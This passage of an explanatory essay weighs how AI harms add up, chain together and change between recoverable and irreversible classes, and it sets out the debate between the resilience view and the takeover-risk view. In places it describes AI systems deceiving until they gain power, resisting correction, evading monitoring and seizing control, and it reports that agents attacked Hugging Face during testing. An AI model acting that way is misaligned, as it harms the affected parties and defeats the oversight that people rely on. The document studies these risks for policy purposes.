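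## Where does the sorting break down?

The comparison table rates each harm separately, as of late 2026. But harms can add up or trigger one another, and their recoverability changes over time. People also disagree about how to rate them.

### Repairable harms that add up

Suppose a local newspaper loses 2% of its readers whenever someone passes off an AI-made fake as its work, and half of those readers later come back. Each incident permanently reduces its readership by 1%, so an assessor would reasonably call the harm recoverable. But if the paper can't survive with less than 60% of its original readers, it closes after 51 such incidents, even though none was worse than the others.

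*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. A *decisive* risk leads to a sudden, overwhelming event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. An *accumulative* risk builds up as smaller harms, usually treated as ethical or social problems, together pass a critical threshold. Chin describes a similar path, in which disruptions weaken society until one more event triggers a catastrophe.

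Ord, by contrast, defines an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event. This disagreement is partly about words, since Ord could call the newspaper's 51st incident the decisive one. But an editor who worried only about decisive incidents would have ignored the first 50, which made the 51st fatal.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) object that Kasirzadeh's account still depends heavily on attackers. They worry more about people and companies using AI for their own ordinary purposes, and they expect the accumulated harm to be extremely serious but probably not existential. Another difficulty is that nobody knows where society's thresholds are, or whether repair would keep pace with the damage. The newspaper, for example, would never close if it gained new readers faster than it lost old ones.

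In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) apply a similar idea to human influence over institutions. They argue that people could lose this influence gradually, without a breakthrough in AI or a hostile system, because existing incentives favour giving AI more of the work. Suppose a government gets most of its money from taxes on wages. A general strike would cut its revenue, so it has a reason to listen to workers. If AI later does most of the work and its owners pay most of the taxes, a strike would cost the government little, and it would have less reason to listen.

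Each step toward a harm may be reversible on its own. A bank can replace its AI loan officers with people, but it may then lose customers to cheaper rivals, so the banks would have to switch back together. An assessor who rated each bank's decision separately would call them all reversible, even if nobody could reverse the overall result. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think preventing such harms would require international coordination and comprehensive regulation.

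*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. both assume uninterrupted technological progress. A society with failing institutions might stop producing advanced chips, or voters might limit AI while they still can. But voters would first have to notice what they were losing, which is hard when the loss is slow.

*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) describes how AI could cause several kinds of harm that interact, making the total much worse than the sum of the separate harms and leading to an existential catastrophe.

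Harms interact most visibly when they need the same responders. Suppose one team can contain either a cyberattack or an outbreak in 10 days, and each has a recovery window of 15 days. If the two begin a month apart, the team contains both in time. If they begin on the same day, the team contains the second five days too late if it handles them one at a time, and misses both windows if it splits its effort equally.

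Bales suggests four ways in which AI could weaken society's ability to respond:

- Unemployment and inequality could cause unrest that weakens the state.
- Dealing with constant attacks could use up money and staff, as COVID-19 did in British hospitals.
- Rich people could protect themselves with private hospitals and gated communities, and so see less need to act.
- Disinformation could prevent people from agreeing on what the problem is.

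Bales deliberately leaves out most of the ways AI or its accidents might help. For example, a dramatic accident could lead to regulation that prevents other harms, and AI could make governments more capable. The model therefore shows that a polycrisis is possible, but not how likely it is. The step from interacting harms to an existential catastrophe is the weakest, and Bales calls it speculative. The most persuasive part is the narrower claim that an AI system could more easily seize power in a society that was already in disarray and had handed much of its decision-making to AI.

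Many small harms can together become irreversible in the same way as one large harm, by leaving no one able to respond or nothing to rebuild from. The same test therefore applies to both. However, a country can recover from one scam call but perhaps not from a hundred million a year, so assessors' ratings need to account for how often a harm occurs and how long each repair takes.

### A repairable event that leads to an unrepairable one

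Harms can also form a chain. Bales mentions that cyberattacks could help dangerous weapons spread by making it harder to control the knowledge behind them. The table shows such a chain, with invented odds that each event eventually leads to the last.

| Event | Can people undo it? | What could still stop the chain | Odds of reaching the last event |
|---|---|---|---|
| A scammer tricks an AI company's employee into revealing a password | Yes, by changing it | The company's other security | 1 in 1,000,000 |
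| An intruder copies the model weights | No | Keeping copies from would-be attackers | 1 in 10,000 |
| Someone uses the model to try to make a dangerous organism | Partly | DNA screening and the police | 1 in 500 |
| The attacker releases the organism | No | Containing the outbreak | 1 in 10 |
| The organism becomes established worldwide | No | Nothing known | Already there |

Labeling a whole chain of events by its last event would make the label useless, because every stolen password would count as a single-shot harm. But the release might look no worse than a few infections if only the immediate damage counted.

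The label should be based on the release of the pathogen, because that is the first event after which one more failure would be final. If DNA screening misses the attacker's order, the police may still make an arrest, and health workers may still contain an outbreak. After the release, only containment remains.

The copied weights are not single-shot, but they are more dangerous than the stolen password because people can keep trying to misuse them. The scammer has to start again once the company changes the password, whereas a copy of the weights stays in circulation. The label doesn't capture this difference. If the 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster applied every year instead of once, the chance over 50 years would be about 1 in 200.

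Password theft is worth preventing even when it is classified as a mild harm, because it can lead to more serious ones. Requiring employees to log in with a physical security key could break that chain far more cheaply than any later measure.

### When should a harm change class?

New laws and reserves can make a harm easier to recover from. Britain's refund rules raised the share of fraud losses that victims get back within a year, and a stock of respirators could keep a country running through a pandemic it can't contain.

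Faster attacks and new dependencies can have the opposite effect. Criminals who break into a network now hand over access in seconds instead of hours. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that AI is becoming integral to US critical infrastructure faster than people can guard against the risks. If a water company lets AI run its pumps and its experienced operators retire, it may no longer be able to fall back on manual controls the way Ukrainian electricity companies did in 2015.

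Assessors should move a harm to a milder class only after responders have shown that they can usually detect and contain it within the recovery window. The evidence could come from real incidents or from unannounced exercises of a similar size, but not from a new law or a year without incidents. Responders should also have rebuilt something from their reserves, since an untested backup may not work.

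Even a perfect record in exercises doesn't show that failures are very rare. If responders succeed in 30 exercises out of 30, their true failure rate is probably below 10%, because a rate of 10% would produce that record only about 4% of the time. But a rate of 1% would produce it 74% of the time, so the record can't rule that rate out. That uncertainty may be acceptable for bank fraud, but not for a harm where a single failure would be irreversible.

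Moving a harm to a more serious class should require less evidence than moving it to a less serious one. For example, one failed exercise may show that responders are too slow, or a test may show that an AI model can do in minutes what used to take attackers days.

Evidence about harms that have never happened has to be indirect. For example, researchers could measure how much food mirror bacteria would find in soil and water without creating the bacteria. If there were very little food, experts could lower their estimate of the danger.

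Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster to Estimate Its Costs*, proposes insurance prices as another source of evidence. The US government has required insurers for years to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and Carpenter wants it to do the same for the most severe AI risks. Officials could then track whether the prices rose. But they would learn little from the price of insuring against a harm so large that no insurer would survive to pay the claims.

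### What does a wrong label cost?

Even for software tools, Sufi's review changed about half of the draft ratings. Estimates of catastrophic risk are much less certain. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such estimates have no sound basis, because there are no similar past events to count, as there are for car accidents, and no precise model, as there is for poker. Forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude.

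The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that this is also true of nuclear war, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider a less speculative risk. Two groups of skilled forecasters differed by a factor of ten on the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war. The paper also points out that being very unsure about a danger is no reason to ignore it.

This uncertainty lets people choose a label that suits their policy. A company can call a harm recoverable to avoid regulation, and a government can call one irreversible to gain new powers. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan give examples of governments going too far. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, the first draft of a US Senate bill would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet. The government also restricted encryption software, which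 later became the basis of online banking.

They suggest demanding stronger justification for restrictions that rest on harm that has not yet happened, burden people not responsible for the harm, or bypass normal lawmaking. The more of these features a restriction has, the stronger its justification should be.

Wrongly calling a harm irreversible and wrongly calling it recoverable can have very different costs. Suppose an unnecessary ban costs $3 billion a year, and officials review it every two years with an even chance of discovering the mistake. The ban would last four years on average and cost $12 billion. If wrongly calling the harm recoverable would cost $500 billion, officials should treat it as irreversible when they think there is more than about a 2.3% chance that it is. Without reviews, the ban might last 30 years and cost $90 billion, which would raise the threshold to about 15%.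 Regular reviews therefore make caution easier to justify because they shorten unnecessary bans.

Even so, officials should not put every doubtful case in the worst class. If they ban 100 technologies and only two are dangerous, the 98 mistaken bans cost almost $1.2 trillion, more than the $1 trillion that the other two save. This resembles Wildavsky's objection to guarding against every possible harm. Sunstein warned that delay can be irreversible too.

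### The case for resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to depend less on predicting which harms will be catastrophic. They favour *resilience*, which they define, following Marchant and Stevens, as a system's capacity to deal with harm. They argue that regulators can rarely identify AI's risks before people use it, so precaution works poorly. Making companies pay for harm afterwards works better, but the cause is often hard to prove, and fear of lawsuits can discourage useful products. A resilient society prepares to limit the damage, even from harms that nobody predicted.

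Many of Narayanan and Kapoor's proposals would help no matter how AI develops. Governments could support a free press, hire technical experts, set up early warning systems and protect whistleblowers. Other proposals, such as encouraging open-weight models and having several regulators instead of one, could make a superintelligent system harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor would pursue these cautiously and be ready to change course.

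The main alternative is *nonproliferation*, which means keeping powerful AI in few hands. They object that it creates single points of failure. If hospitals and banks all depend on the same few models, one flaw exposes them all, much as computer worms in the 2000s exploited the fact that so many computers ran Microsoft Windows. If someone leaks the weights or finds a much cheaper way to train a model, a country that has relied on nonproliferation may have no other defence ready.

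In a 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan cite computer security as a precedent. Automated tools that anyone can download have long found software flaws on a scale no person could match. Defenders still benefited, partly because they have better access to their own systems than attackers do. Early internet worms caused billions of dollars in damage, but companies responded with better software and faster patching, and governments did not restrict access to computers.

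*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, also by Narayanan and Kapoor, explains this optimism. It argues that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, so there are many points between a new capability and its effects where someone can intervene. The guide adds that resilience helps against diffuse harms as well as potential catastrophes, so resilience is relevant to accumulation.

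Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a repeated cycle. People identify and assess the risks and then the possible responses, carry out the best responses, and measure how well they work. A society is resilient if it can run this cycle well. AI makes that harder because it changes quickly, may affect many people at once and can cause harm indirectly.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and people and organisations to change more slowly. They call resilience the most neglected defence and want it to become central, with alignment as one of several other defences. They also argue that institutions need serious reform, because protecting them as they are would block useful change.

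Some people who reject the comparison with earlier technologies still accept part of the policy. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* argues that AI's effects could begin gradually even if AI is unlike past technologies, but agrees that defenders must not slow down while attackers speed up.

In practice, governments have invested little in resilience. Kapoor and Narayanan admit this and don't expect a smooth transition by default. A president can restrict AI companies with a single order, whereas resilience requires legislators, agencies, hospitals and many others to act together. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that governments should get better at this, since the next technology will require it too.

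### Does adaptation need failures that people survive?

People can repeat the cycle only if they survive the first failure. Derek Thompson, a journalist who is more worried about AI's dangers than Narayanan and Kapoor are, summarises the historical pattern behind their view, in which coal mining and meatpacking each went through a chaotic period before regulation made them safer. But an explosion in one coal mine left other mines to protect and legislators to pass new laws, whereas a single-shot harm would not.

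The AI Futures Project agrees that monitoring and audits help control AI systems while their abilities are close to human, because they allow time to find better methods, but it doubts that they would keep working against far more capable systems. It also compares waiting for firm evidence to how some people in early March 2020 considered a COVID-19 pandemic too speculative to worry about.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that a dangerous system would first fail in ways that people can survive. Organisations give AI important work only after it has proved reliable at less important tasks. If someone tells a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it ignores traffic laws, its owners will shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusts it with a factory. A deceptive system might behave well until it gained more power, but they consider deception an engineering problem and expect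 advances in AI to help people detect it.

The incidents of July 2026 support part of this answer, because OpenAI's agents misbehaved early and the damage was limited. But OpenAI was slow to act on the warnings, and the agents attacked Hugging Face during testing. The attack counts against the claim that risks arise only from deployment, since Hugging Face never had a chance to decide whether to trust the agents.

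Narayanan and Kapoor's stronger answer is that resilience includes measures taken before any harm occurs. Respirators can protect people in the first outbreak of a new disease, and a country can learn from ordinary outbreaks whether its workers know how to use them. A defence against an AI system that resists correction is much harder to test, because weaker systems may not behave the same way. Resilience is therefore more useful against pandemics than against a permanent loss of control.

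The two sides have agreed on one sign that Narayanan and Kapoor were wrong. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in November 2025, they and three members of the opposing camp considered AI that could do virtually everything people can do, but faster and more cheaply. Narayanan and Kapoor say that if developers build and deploy such AI within a decade, their view will have failed or stopped being useful. But a government that waited for this result would learn it only after the system was in use.

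Some measures can begin before that result is known. Both sides want independent audits, stronger protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They also agree that current AI should not have autonomous control over critical systems such as nuclear weapons and data centres.
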